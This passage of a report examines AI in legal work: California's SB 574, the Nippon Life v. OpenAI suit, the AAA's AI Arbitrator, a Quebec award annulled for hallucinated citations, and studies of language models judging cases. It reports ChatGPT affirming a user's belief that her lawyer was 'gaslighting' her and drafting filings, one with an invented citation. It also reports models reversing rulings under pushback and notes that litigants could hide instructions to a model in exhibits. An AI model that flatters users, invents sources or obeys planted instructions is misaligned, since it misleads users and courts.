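California has made some of these duties statutory with SB 574, which legislators passed 75–0 and 40–0, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances*, and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI and bars court filings that contain any citation a responsible lawyer has not personally verified. The rule covers citations from an associate or an old brief as well as those from AI, according to the law firm Holland & Knight, quoted in Carolino's *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (2026).

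### Chatbots that advise the public

SB 574's duties on legal work apply to lawyers, not to companies whose chatbots advise people who don't have a lawyer. Kalish (2026) reports in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that two recent studies flagged AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people who represent themselves. AI-detection software makes mistakes, so the true share is uncertain, but it has risen every year since ChatGPT's release.

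The main test case began on 4 March 2026, when Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in Chicago. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim with the insurer in January 2024. Nippon alleges that a year later, after her lawyer told her she could not reopen the case, she asked ChatGPT whether he had been "gaslighting" her. ChatGPT agreed, and she dismissed her lawyers and used it to write more than 60 filings, one with an invented citation. Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI hit with lawsuit claiming ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed lawyer*.

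In May OpenAI asked the judge to end the case, arguing that people who misuse ChatGPT are responsible for what they file. It also argued that a program that predicts text cannot have the knowledge or intent needed to interfere with a settlement or abet an abuse of the courts. Nippon replied that OpenAI's own intent is what matters. Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency, since it also praises ChatGPT for widening access to justice. But a tool can be useful without intending anything. Intent also matters mainly to Nippon's claims other than the licensing claim, which depends on whether writing a motion for someone is practising law, and whether OpenAI or the user did it.

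The case was still pending in October, and a ruling may not settle the matter even in Illinois. Nippon relied on a nineteenth-century law written for unlicensed individuals, but a 1917 Illinois law that bans corporations from providing legal services seems to fit the case better.

When Nippon sued, New York lawmakers were advancing a bill to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in the states this year, not all of them about legal advice. Companies could obey a ban on posing as a lawyer fairly easily, with a label of the kind Texas has accepted since 1999. A ban on giving legal advice would be much more disruptive, because chatbots would have to refuse ordinary questions about leases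 and parking fines.

### Protection for clients or for lawyers

Defenders of licensing argue that people can't judge legal advice until it is too late. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a filing signed by an unlicensed agent, reasoning that the law protected litigants from "pretenders". Opponents of the Texas bill warned that someone misled by a program, unlike a client with a bad lawyer, could not sue for malpractice or complain to the bar. In the Upsolve case, civil legal services and civil rights organisations backed New York, according to Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law*. Groups that represent poor clients have little income to protect from free volunteers, so their support is good evidence that the concern is sincere.

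Critics regard the rules as a way for lawyers to keep out competitors. The libertarian Cato Institute's brief *Upsolve v. James* argues that established lawyers historically championed the rules for this reason. Texas gave lawyers a majority on the committee that decided whom to pursue, and nobody could identify a customer harmed by the products it attacked. Fischer cites a 1974 ABA survey in which 82% of respondents agreed that nonlawyers could do many legal tasks as well as lawyers and for less money.

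The rules can serve to protect both clients and lawyers' income. It is more useful to ask whether unlicensed help leaves people worse off than the help they would otherwise get, which for many debtors is none. That question remains unresolved after the Upsolve litigation, because the district court ruled without evidence of harm. The answer also matters for forecasting, because good test results should persuade regulators to relax rules that mainly protect clients, while more capable software will meet stronger opposition if the rules mainly protect income.

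### Dates, and the limits of the rules for adjudicators

| Service | Working system | Official permission | Routine use | Deciding role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quicken Family Lawyer, Texas | By 1997 | 1999, by statute | No figures | None |
| LegalZoom, North Carolina | By 2003 | 2003, disputed from 2008, settled October 2015 | No figures | None |
| Garfield, England | By 2025 | By May 2025 | No figures | None |
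| General chatbots used for legal help | By 2023 | No specific permission; Nippon Life case pending | By 2026, judging from court filings | None |

The software was already on sale before the disputes in Texas and North Carolina began, and millions of people could ask chatbots legal questions before any court considered whether that was allowed. Licensing rules have therefore affected the labels and terms of these products more than their availability. By contrast, Upsolve's volunteers asked a court before starting and are still waiting.

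Rules against the unauthorized practice of law hardly apply to adjudicators, because the rules define practice as advising or representing someone, and a judge has no client. Constitutions and statutes determine who may be a judge, and their requirements vary considerably. The US Constitution doesn't require federal judges to be lawyers. Texas requires a law licence for its district judges but not for its justices of the peace, who decide small claims. Where a licence is required, software can't qualify as a judge, but a licensed judge can still use it.

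Arbitrators usually need no licence, since the parties choose them. But California's SB 574 prohibits arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI, or from relying on information it supplies from outside the record without first telling the parties (CalMatters, *SB 574*, 2026). Before the bill passed, Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 Proposes AI Regulations for Attorneys, Arbitrators* concluded that it would keep the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator out of California cases.

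The law bans delegation by lawyers and arbitrators but largely lets the judiciary set its own limits. An earlier version of the bill would have made judges disclose any reliance on generative AI in their rulings. The final law only requires the Judicial Council, which writes rules for California's courts, to revisit one of its standards.

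## Arbitration: the AAA's AI Arbitrator and an annulled award in Quebec

California's new law threatens to keep out the AI arbitrator of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that has administered more than eight million disputes since 1926. In November 2025 the AAA began offering a program that drafts the award in certain construction disputes for a human arbitrator to revise and sign. In a separate matter involving AI, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award in April 2026 because the arbitrator's key legal sources did not exist. Arbitration looks like the easiest place for AI to start deciding cases because the parties can agree to it without waiting for a legislature or a rules committee, but the AAA has found it hard to get both sides to agree.

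### Consent and limited review

Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, American courts enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, so two companies that want software to draft their award can write that into their agreement. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), however, the Ohio State law professor Amy Schmitz doubts that courts would enforce an award that no person had approved.

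The Act also lets courts set aside an award only on narrow grounds. David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, told Bloomberg Government that the arbitrators must have exceeded their powers, engaged in misconduct or shown bias. Courts generally cannot examine the arbitrators' reasoning.

Most other countries have similar limits. The New York Convention, a treaty under which courts enforce foreign awards, lets a court refuse enforcement if the arbitrators did not follow the procedure the parties had agreed on. The Model Law, a United Nations template for national arbitration statutes, allows annulment on the same ground. Someone who challenges an AI-written award is therefore more likely to succeed by attacking how the arbitrator reached it than by showing that it is wrong.

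### From filing to signature

Suppose a drywall subcontractor claims $40,000 in unpaid invoices, and the general contractor replies that the work was defective. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February, set out what happens next if both want to use the AI Arbitrator:

1. The subcontractor files the claim online and pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's fees and the human arbitrator's pay.
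2. The contractor has 10 business days to accept the process. If it refuses, the AAA refunds the fee, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if the contract provides for that.
3. The subcontractor submits its arguments and evidence, the contractor answers, and the subcontractor replies. Each has 10 business days per document, with one possible extension of five days. There is no hearing.
4. The program summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties correct or comment on the summaries.
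5. The program analyses the main issues, the human arbitrator responds to the analysis, and the program drafts an award with brief reasons.
6. The human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs it, normally within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

The program also chooses the human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. That person must disclose any connection with the parties, and the AAA replaces them if either side objects on grounds such as bias. Once the arbitrator signs, the parties have 10 business days to point out clerical or arithmetical errors, but the arbitrator cannot reconsider the decision itself.

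According to the American Arbitration Association's web page *AI Arbitrator*, the subcontractor and the contractor can see the case summaries but not the program's analysis of the issues or its draft award. If the program concluded that the drywall was sound and the human arbitrator disagreed, neither side would find out.

According to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), the AAA built its AI arbitrator with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm that hosted a webinar with an AAA official, says the system was trained on more than 1,500 construction awards. Specialists then refined it with labelled examples. Past awards are a natural source because they record how experienced arbitrators reasoned about defects, delays and unpaid invoices. But no appeal court corrected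 the arbitrators' legal mistakes, so the training data probably includes errors that appeals would have partly filtered out of court judgments.

The software still had faults eight months after its launch. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* of 9 July 2026 warn that the analysis of key issues sometimes fails to appear, and that one screen may wrongly report that the claimant filed no position statement. The AAA asks users who notice this to contact it so that it can confirm the arbitrator has everything. The notes also limit the service to claims for money and exclude binding arbitration in California, where a ban on delegation by arbitrators takes effect six months later.

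### The savings the AAA claims

The AAA says that its program resolves cases 20–25% faster and cuts costs by 35–45%, but it has not published the data behind these figures. If the cost figure refers to the $2,500 fee, an ordinary documents-only case would cost between about $3,850 and $4,550. The comparison leaves out what each side pays its own lawyers, which could easily be more.

The time savings are harder to reconcile. The AAA also told Bloomberg Government that the program shortens a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, a cut of 40–50%. A cut of 20–25% would leave 45–60 days. The rules allow 40 business days for the contractor's acceptance and the three submissions, then time for comments, then five business days for the award. If both sides use all their time, a case takes at least nine weeks, or 63 days. The shorter estimates therefore depend on the parties filing early, which the contractor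 in the example has little reason to do.

The figures that the AAA calls "early results" cannot have come from finished cases. The American Arbitration Association (2025) had already promised savings of more than 35% in a leaflet dated 8 October, almost four weeks before the launch. The law firm Faegre Drinker, in *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions*, attributes the figures to early testing. Testing can show how long the software takes and how long an arbitrator spends on a sample file, but not how real opponents behave when one of them benefits from delay.

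### Cases, changes to the draft and expansion

By March 2026, four months after its launch, the AI Arbitrator had not produced an award, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The law firm attributes this partly to the need for both parties to consent. In early December, the AAA's web page for the service still did not give the number of cases or awards.

A low count is not surprising, because the two sides rarely want the same thing once a dispute has begun. The subcontractor waiting for $40,000 would like a decision next month, while the contractor may prefer to keep the money for another six months and may also expect a human arbitrator at a hearing to sympathise with its complaints about the drywall. Companies can avoid this problem by agreeing to the AI Arbitrator when they sign a contract, before either knows who will be the claimant. But a clause signed in early 2026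 produces a case only if a dispute follows, so even a popular clause would take a year or more to show up in the figures.

The AAA also has not published how often the human arbitrator changes the draft. Travers Smith, a London law firm, wrote that parties would be interested to know whether the human had confirmed or overturned the program's decision in each case. The AAA should be able to track these changes, since LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI-Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025) reports that arbitrators' edits feed back into the system.

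The AAA has delivered part of the expansion it promised. The service covered only construction disputes when Quinn Emanuel wrote about it in mid-May 2026, and by December it also covered commercial disputes. It remains limited to two parties. The AAA had promised multi-party and cross-border cases only in later phases, and Bloomberg Government reported that the AAA eventually expects to cover consumer and employment disputes. The AAA has also launched a Resolution Simulator, which gives a non-binding prediction of the outcome from one side's submission, so a company can use it without its opponent's consent.

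There is little evidence about what users of arbitration think of its use of AI. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports a joint study with the legal research company Jus Mundi, in which arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trusted it significantly more than those who do not. People who already trust AI are also more likely to use it, so this difference does not establish the title's claim that experience builds trust. Both sponsors offer AI products. The respondents were also professionals, and their trust in a research tool is weak evidence of whether a contractor would let a program draft the decision in its $40,000 dispute.

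### The dispute in ARIHQ v. Santé Québec

The Quebec case concerned a 2018 agreement between ARIHQ, a nonprofit association of residential care providers, and the province's health minister. ARIHQ signed it on behalf of Centre de Santé Osman, which houses adults who need care. Anyone with a complaint under the agreement had to give written notice within 90 days. In 2021 Osman and the health authority, Santé Québec, disagreed over retroactive payments. ARIHQ gave notice of a claim for about C$1,225,000 nearly three years later.

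Quebec law normally allows three years for such a claim. The claim was far too late under the contract but apparently in time under the general law, so the result depended on whether a contract could shorten the period. The arbitrator held that it could, citing earlier judgments and scholarly books, and dismissed the claim. *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a Wolters Kluwer commentary on the judgment, reports that the court found overwhelming evidence that these sources were hallucinations, meaning that a language model had invented them.

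ARIHQ and Osman asked the Superior Court to annul the award, arguing that the 90-day limit violated public order and that the arbitrator had not followed the proper procedure because an AI appeared to have drafted the award.

### Why the court called it delegation

Quebec's Code of Civil Procedure allows a court to annul an award if the arbitrator departed from the applicable procedure. The court had to find a departure serious enough to undermine the integrity of the arbitration, then consider how it might have affected the award.

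The court started from the parties' freedom to choose who decides their dispute. People who pick an arbitrator are entitled to a reasoned decision by that person, so the arbitrator may not delegate the core of the job to anyone else, human or machine. The court then listed the risks of using AI, including hidden bias, loss of confidentiality, damage to public confidence and the possibility that a program cannot exercise discretion. It concluded that decision-makers who use AI have stricter duties than lawyers who do, because the legitimacy of a ruling depends on the decision-maker's own reasons.

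The invented sources were central to the arbitrator's reasoning, and he had not checked them. The court therefore held that he had in effect delegated his authority, annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. Wolters Kluwer believes this was the first time a court had set aside an AI-drafted award.

That last step is open to question, because a fake citation proves only that the arbitrator didn't look the case up. He may have read the contract, decided for himself that 90 days meant 90 days, and only then used a chatbot to find support. The court would presumably answer that reasons a machine added afterwards are not his reasons. That standard is demanding, since plenty of human decision-makers also reach a view first and look for authorities later. This award was unusual because nothing was left to support its conclusion once the invented sources were gone.

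The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI, and it said that an award need not be annulled merely because AI helped write it or because some citations are wrong. The award would probably have stood if the arbitrator had verified the sources or if the false ones had concerned a side issue. The line between assistance and replacement therefore depends on whether the arbitrator checked the AI's work and how much any unchecked material mattered, not on how much of the text AI wrote. An award written entirely by AI could stand if the arbitrator had tested every step.

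### Other challenges

The same question came before an American court in *LaPaglia v. Valve*. A man who had lost an arbitration against the video game company Valve accused the AAA's arbitrator of merging claims without consent and using ChatGPT to decide the dispute in 2024. A federal court in California dismissed his petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the ChatGPT allegation. The Federal Arbitration Act does not by itself give federal courts jurisdiction, and the amount in dispute was below the $75,000 required for a case between citizens of different states.

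An American court might not have followed the Quebec court's reasoning. Horton doubts that a hallucinated citation would be enough on its own to overturn an award, since a wrong citation is usually a legal error, and courts generally don't overturn awards for legal errors. A losing party would do better to argue that an arbitrator who lets a program decide has exceeded the powers the contract gave to a person. The Quebec judgment is a better guide outside the United States, because its ground for annulment closely resembles the procedural grounds in the New York Convention and the Model Law. Courts applying those grounds usually ask whether the defect caused substantial injustice, or whether the outcome would have been different without it.

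Law360 reported in *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026) that experts link the spread of AI to an increase in challenges to awards. Few of these challenges are likely to be as easy to prove as ARIHQ's. In *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, Law360 asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI in an award that contains no hallucinations. Arbitration is confidential, so nobody knows how many arbitrators use AI. Newer models with access to legal databases also invent fewer sources, so the kind of evidence that exposed the Quebec arbitrator will become rarer even if delegation to AI becomes more common.

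Users of the AAA's service have already consented to a preliminary decision by AI, so they cannot object to that. They could object that the human arbitrator skipped the review the rules require, which would depart from the agreed procedure, as in Quebec. But they would also have trouble proving it, because the rules bar them from calling the arbitrator or the AAA's staff to testify, and they never see the draft to compare it with the award. The rules also exclude the liability of both the AAA and the arbitrator, though in practice this adds little to the immunity that American arbitrators already have.

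### Is the signature a judgment or a formality?

The AAA holds that the arbitrator who signs an award decides the case, and its October 2025 leaflet describes every award as the human arbitrator's, not the AI's. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, in *The AI Arbitrator*, likewise calls the service a supervised workflow and "not a robot judge". Several features of the service support this view. The arbitrator can rewrite everything and must respond to the program's analysis of each key issue before setting the amounts awarded. The July update fixed a bug that had let arbitrators skip this step. The parties' comments on the summaries may also show the arbitrator that the program misread a document.

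Adjudicators already adopt drafts written by others as their own decisions. Judges sign opinions drafted by their clerks, and large arbitrations often employ a secretary who writes part of the award. After Russia lost the $50 billion Yukos arbitration, it complained that an assistant had written much of the text. The Hague Court of Appeal rejected the complaint in 2020, reasoning that the arbitrators had taken responsibility for the wording. On that logic, a careful arbitrator's signature should arguably count for just as much when a program wrote the draft.

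The case for the opposite answer is that the arbitrator receives a finished award, with reasons and a figure. In LawNext's article, based on an interview with the AAA's president, Bridget McCormack, this arrangement is described as "a very muscular co-pilot". Signing the award is easier than disagreeing with it, which means working out why the program was wrong and writing something better, usually within five business days and for a share of a $2,500 fee. Half of that fee would pay for about three hours of work by an arbitrator who normally charges $400 an hour. The rules call the program's output a "preliminary decision", while the AAA's web page denies that the program makes decisions.

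The earlier cases support both answers. Michigan's investigators upheld thousands of false fraud findings that a computer had flagged, whereas Dane County's court commissioners changed their decisions only modestly when they saw a risk score. Arbitrators probably fall between the two. They are experienced professionals with no boss to overrule them, but they depend on the AAA for appointments, and here the program itself picks them. They also see a full written argument, which is more persuasive than a number from one to six.

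Knowing how often arbitrators change drafts would help, but the figure can mislead without an independent measure of how good the drafts are. Suppose arbitrators change the outcome in four cases out of a hundred. Their review would be excellent if the program had got five cases wrong, but nearly worthless if it had got twenty wrong. The AAA could distinguish the two by giving arbitrators some test files with a deliberate mistake in the draft, such as an overlooked $12,000 payment, and counting how many they catch. It could also have other arbitrators decide the same files without a draft. Both experiments would be inexpensive in documents-only cases because there is no hearing to repeat.

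The AI Arbitrator doesn't have a deciding role, because the contractor's money isn't affected until a person signs the award. The Quebec arbitrator's chatbot formally had no deciding role either, but the court concluded that it had one in effect.

### Dates

| Milestone | AAA's AI Arbitrator | Arbitrators' own use of chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Working system | By November 2025 | By 2024, according to the petition in *LaPaglia* |
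| Official permission | 3 November 2025, by the AAA itself; both parties must also consent | None specific; limits in Quebec from April 2026 and in California from January 2027 |
| Routine use | No award by March 2026; no later count | No figures, because arbitration is confidential |
| Deciding role | None; a human arbitrator signs | None permitted; one in effect, in ARIHQ |

Official permission for the AAA's tool took less than seven weeks, measured from the public announcement on 17 September 2025 to the launch, compared with at least five years for the federal evidence rule. Other institutions have been more cautious. According to Mayer Brown, arbitration bodies in Stockholm, Vienna and China have issued guidelines on AI, but the AAA was the first major one to use a tool that generates awards. JAMS, the AAA's main American competitor, offers AI transcription.

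States may still interfere, as California has, though Horton thinks a complete ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with the federal Act. The larger uncertainty is who will be asked to consent. Two construction companies can bargain over a clause, and either can refuse. If the AAA extends the service to consumer and employment disputes, a phone company or a warehouse operator could put the clause in its standard contract, and millions of people would accept it unread. That would remove the obstacle that has kept the number of cases low, but it would also weaken the Quebec court's premise that the parties chose their decision-maker.

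## Experiments that gave language models the same cases as judges

The AAA has not published how often arbitrators correct its program's drafts, so experiments give the best evidence of how well language models decide disputes. The most useful ones reuse cases that researchers had already given to US federal judges. In one experiment, which used a car accident case, GPT-5 reached the expected legal result in all 200 runs, compared with 52% of the judges. Other studies have found that a model's ruling can change when someone repeats the question or swaps the order of the arguments.

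### A war crimes appeal

In 2016 the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment in which 31 federal judges played appeal judges at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a senior officer of aiding war crimes by supplying the army that committed them. His appeal depended on whether prosecutors had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards the crimes. Some judges received an earlier ruling that this proof was unnecessary, which supported the conviction, and the rest received one that required it, which supported reversal. The researchers also varied the defendant. He was either Ante Horvat, who regretted the war and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

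Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 25 runs for each of the four versions. (Eric Posner teaches law at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran is an independent researcher.) The trial judgment was too long for the model, so it worked from summaries that it had produced itself. Posner and Saran compared its rulings with those of the judges and of 91 law students from a follow-up study. The differences they report imply that these shares of each group upheld the conviction:

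| | Precedent supports conviction | Precedent supports reversal | Sympathetic defendant | Unsympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 65% | 86% | 56% | 93% |
| Students | 92% | 60% | 77% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% | 90% | 84% |

Sympathy had a large effect on the judges' decisions, little on GPT-4o's and none on the students'. Precedent moved the students' and GPT-4o's decisions in the expected direction. The judges' decisions moved in the opposite direction, though 31 judges are too few to rule out chance. The judges and GPT-4o differed most when precedent supported convicting Horvat. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, but only 40% of the judges did.

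GPT-4o followed precedent less strictly than that result suggests, since it upheld about three-quarters of the convictions when precedent favoured reversal. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards upholding, because appeal courts uphold most rulings and its training text reflects this. The judges broke no binding rule, because the earlier ruling was only persuasive in the experiment.

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o rule more like the judges. They told it that real judges consider sympathy, but this did not make it treat Horvat more leniently than Vuković. They also told it to apply legal realism, the view that judges look beyond formal rules to morality and policy. GPT-4o still upheld Horvat's conviction and used policy arguments to defend the precedent.

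Of the six other models tested, all but GPT-4.1 also ruled more like the students than the judges. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model than GPT-4o, followed precedent and ignored sympathy. Its rates of upholding convictions differed from the judges' by about 60 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for GPT-4o.

### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

War crimes appeals are rare, and critics doubted that the result applied to ordinary judging. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran 2026) responded by taking up an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 federal judges in 2017 and 2018. In the case the judges were given, Beatrice Parker is severely injured while her friend Gary Rodgers is driving, and a court values her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The judge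 only has to decide which state's law applies.

The answer depends on where the court sits. Wyoming has a fixed rule and applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the designers took to mean the state where both people lived. If two Nebraskans crash in Kansas, a Wyoming court should apply Kansas's cap and a South Dakota court should not. The designers also swapped the two states and varied which party seemed more sympathetic, which made eight versions.

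GPT-5 received the findings of fact, both sides' arguments and the cited cases word for word, 25 times for each version of the case. The judges received the same material and had 50 minutes. Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges.

| Decision-maker | Rulings that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
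| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

In every case, GPT-4.1 chose the law of the state where both people lived, which was the right answer in South Dakota and the wrong one in Wyoming. Posner and Saran also checked whether GPT-5 might have learned the answers from the published study. It could not identify the source of the materials, and several times attributed them to another law professor, Cass Sunstein.

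### What counts as an error

Posner and Saran treat a ruling as an error if it departs from the answer the designers built into the case. This is fairly uncontroversial for Wyoming, but they doubt it for South Dakota. The standard there also requires courts to weigh where the injury and the driving took place, and an official comment says only that the shared home state is "likely" to matter most. A judge who chose the other state may have used the discretion the standard allows.

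The 52% figure depends heavily on this point, because 48 of the 61 judges had the South Dakota version. Only 22 of those 48 gave the expected answer, compared with 10 of the 13 who had the Wyoming version. The fairest comparison is therefore 100% for GPT-5 against 77% for the judges under a clear rule, though the 77% comes from only 13 judges.

Many of the South Dakota departures were still plain mistakes. The legal test is where the two people lived when the accident happened, and Rodgers moves away afterward. But 14 of the 26 judges who gave the unexpected answer reasoned that the two lived in different states. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong rulings.

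### Does following the rules make a better judge?

Other departures may have been deliberate. Only 31% of the judges applied the Kansas cap, although the expected answer called for it in 46% of their cases. Posner and Saran suggest that judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman two-thirds of her damages, and that a vague standard let them justify not applying the cap. The sample is too small to confirm this, but the sentiment is common. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind, and the Kansas Supreme Court struck down that state's cap in 2019, after the experiment.

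Legal realists would say that such departures spare people absurd results, preserve public confidence and help the law change. If every court in 2017 had applied the cap as readily as GPT-5, judges would have put less pressure on a rule that Kansas soon abandoned. Formalists reply that legislatures make rules to bind judges. Posner and Saran cite a 2018 study of bail in New York, where judges were legally required to consider only flight risk, but many also considered the seriousness of the crime. A statistical model that predicted flight could have cut jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime.

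In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran lean towards the realists. They argue that GPT-4o must be the worse judge because it ruled like the students, and nobody thinks students make better judges than professionals. This doesn't follow, because students can be worse judges overall and still be better at ignoring a defendant's charm. The war crimes appeal also reflects poorly on discretion. No judge mentioned sympathy in the written reasons, so a defendant as unlikeable as Vuković would have had nothing to challenge. The objection to the damages cap is easier to defend because a judge can state it openly and a higher court can accept or reject it.

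A better argument for human judges is that their disagreements expose rules that work badly. A single model used in every courtroom would give much the same answer everywhere. Posner and Saran end by imagining AI deciding low-stakes disputes that depend on mechanical rules, with human judges reviewing the results.

### Different answers to the same question

GPT-4o was also inconsistent. When Posner and Saran repeated the war crimes experiment with the same settings, 24 of the 100 rulings changed.

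In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) measured this instability on a larger scale. They took 500 federal appeals in which one judge had dissented, had a model summarise the facts and both sides' arguments, and put each case to three models 20 times with randomness set to the minimum. They called a model unstable on a case if any of its 20 answers differed. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, was unstable on 14 of the 50 cases it received. A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers and found that the models had weighed the arguments differently, but that none of the analysis was unsound.

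Those models are now old, and later tests cover only some of the same questions. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, repeatedly gave newer models 15 split appeals without any arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave their usual answer between 89% and 97% of the time. They may be much steadier than the older models, but this rate is not comparable with the share of cases on which a model changes its answer at least once in 20 runs. A model that gave its usual answer 95% of the time on every case would change at least once on 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% of them. That share would be far lower if the odd answers all came from a few hard cases.

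Consistent answers can also be wrong. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash assessed 30 points in contracts twelve times each, under slightly different conditions. It gave the same answer all twelve times on 25 of the points, and four of those 25 answers were wrong.

### How easily advocates sway AI judges

Suttle and Lillis mainly studied persuasion. Their 15 appeals came from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of each appeal, and 20 judge set-ups (models at different reasoning settings) ruled on pairs of these arguments. Because each advocate appeared at random on either side, it should have won about half the time if only the merits mattered. The study measures how far the results depart from that:

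persuadability = |wins of advocate 1 − wins of advocate 2| ÷ (2 × number of trials)

On average, the stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of trials, depending on the judge. "AI models in legal settings can be very persuadable," Suttle said in Scottish Legal News' *Study*. The researchers worry that parties with better lawyers or better AI tools would gain an advantage.

The win rate above 90% came from a DeepSeek model, and the stronger advocate swayed the best models less. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 as judges, the stronger advocate won about 60–63% of the time on average and 66–79% in the most lopsided pairing. Swapping the order of the arguments reversed 11–18% of the rulings by the leading models and 58% of those by the small GPT-5-nano. The newest judge in the study was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which replaced Gemini 3 Pro in some later trials, so the results are weak evidence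 about the strongest models of late 2026.

No human judges took this test, and a judge who never responded to a better argument would also be a bad judge. When two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, they agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100. Human audiences can be swayed too. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI changed people's minds more reliably than world championship debaters did, though the audience was the general public and the subject was not law.

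After ruling on a case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read an argument for the losing side. It changed its ruling in 11–18% of trials when the argument was presented as a new case, and in 55–66% when it was presented as a reply to the model's own decision. This is worrying whatever the human baseline, because an AI judge that let the losing party respond to a draft could end up rewarding persistence. University of Arizona News' *Study* likewise reports that seven models gave way to mistaken users in conversation, a weakness that tests using single questions can miss.

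### What the tests leave out

In both of Posner and Saran's experiments, the facts were settled before the model saw the case, and no witnesses testified. In the dispute over the tenant's deposit, by contrast, the two sides may disagree about when the mark on the floor appeared, and a judge can question both and notice if one contradicts a dated photograph. The human judges also had less time than usual and no help from clerks or colleagues, so their scores probably understate how well they do in court.

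The experiments also supplied the relevant law. A model that has to find the law itself may pick the wrong version. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), nine model set-ups scored above 70% on cases governed by current statutes and below 25% on cases governed by an older version. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol got 41% of the old-law cases right at its lowest effort setting and 33% at its highest. Courts regularly apply old law because disputes often concern events from years earlier.

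No one in these experiments tried to cheat. A real litigant could hide instructions to the model in an exhibit, or forge the exhibit. Even an honest litigant could test a hundred drafts of a brief on the same public model and file the one that won most often, which no one can do with a human judge.

### Whether capability still holds adoption back

AI's capability is no longer the main obstacle to adoption in disputes that turn on documents, agreed facts and a clear rule. GPT-5 passed a test on such disputes in 2025, and AI has also done well on legal knowledge. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) reports that sixteen professors compared answers to 40 contract law questions without knowing who had written them, and preferred the AI's to their colleagues' 75% of the time. Many small claims and benefit appeals would turn on documents and a clear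 rule once somebody had established the facts.

Capability is still a constraint where witnesses disagree or a party has reason to manipulate the system. Better models may remove that constraint, but a court can't infer this from a test with agreed facts and honest briefs. It would need a test that uses case files with disputed facts and has people trying to trick the model.

A system's capability does not determine whether it is adopted. Michigan adopted MiDAS even though it was error-prone, and the British Nationality Act program went unused despite being capable. Judges already use language models for research and drafting, so the remaining question for simple cases is who is allowed to put a model's ruling into effect.

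## How courts use AI, and the rules that keep the decision with a human judge

Most US federal judges have tried AI in their work, but few use it every day, and hardly any use it to write rulings. Courts in China, Brazil and India have introduced their own AI tools but insist that a judge makes the decision. No country's courts appear to let software decide a contested case alone. Germany comes closest, because its courts have used computers since the 1980s to issue payment orders for undisputed debts.

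### What US federal judges do with AI

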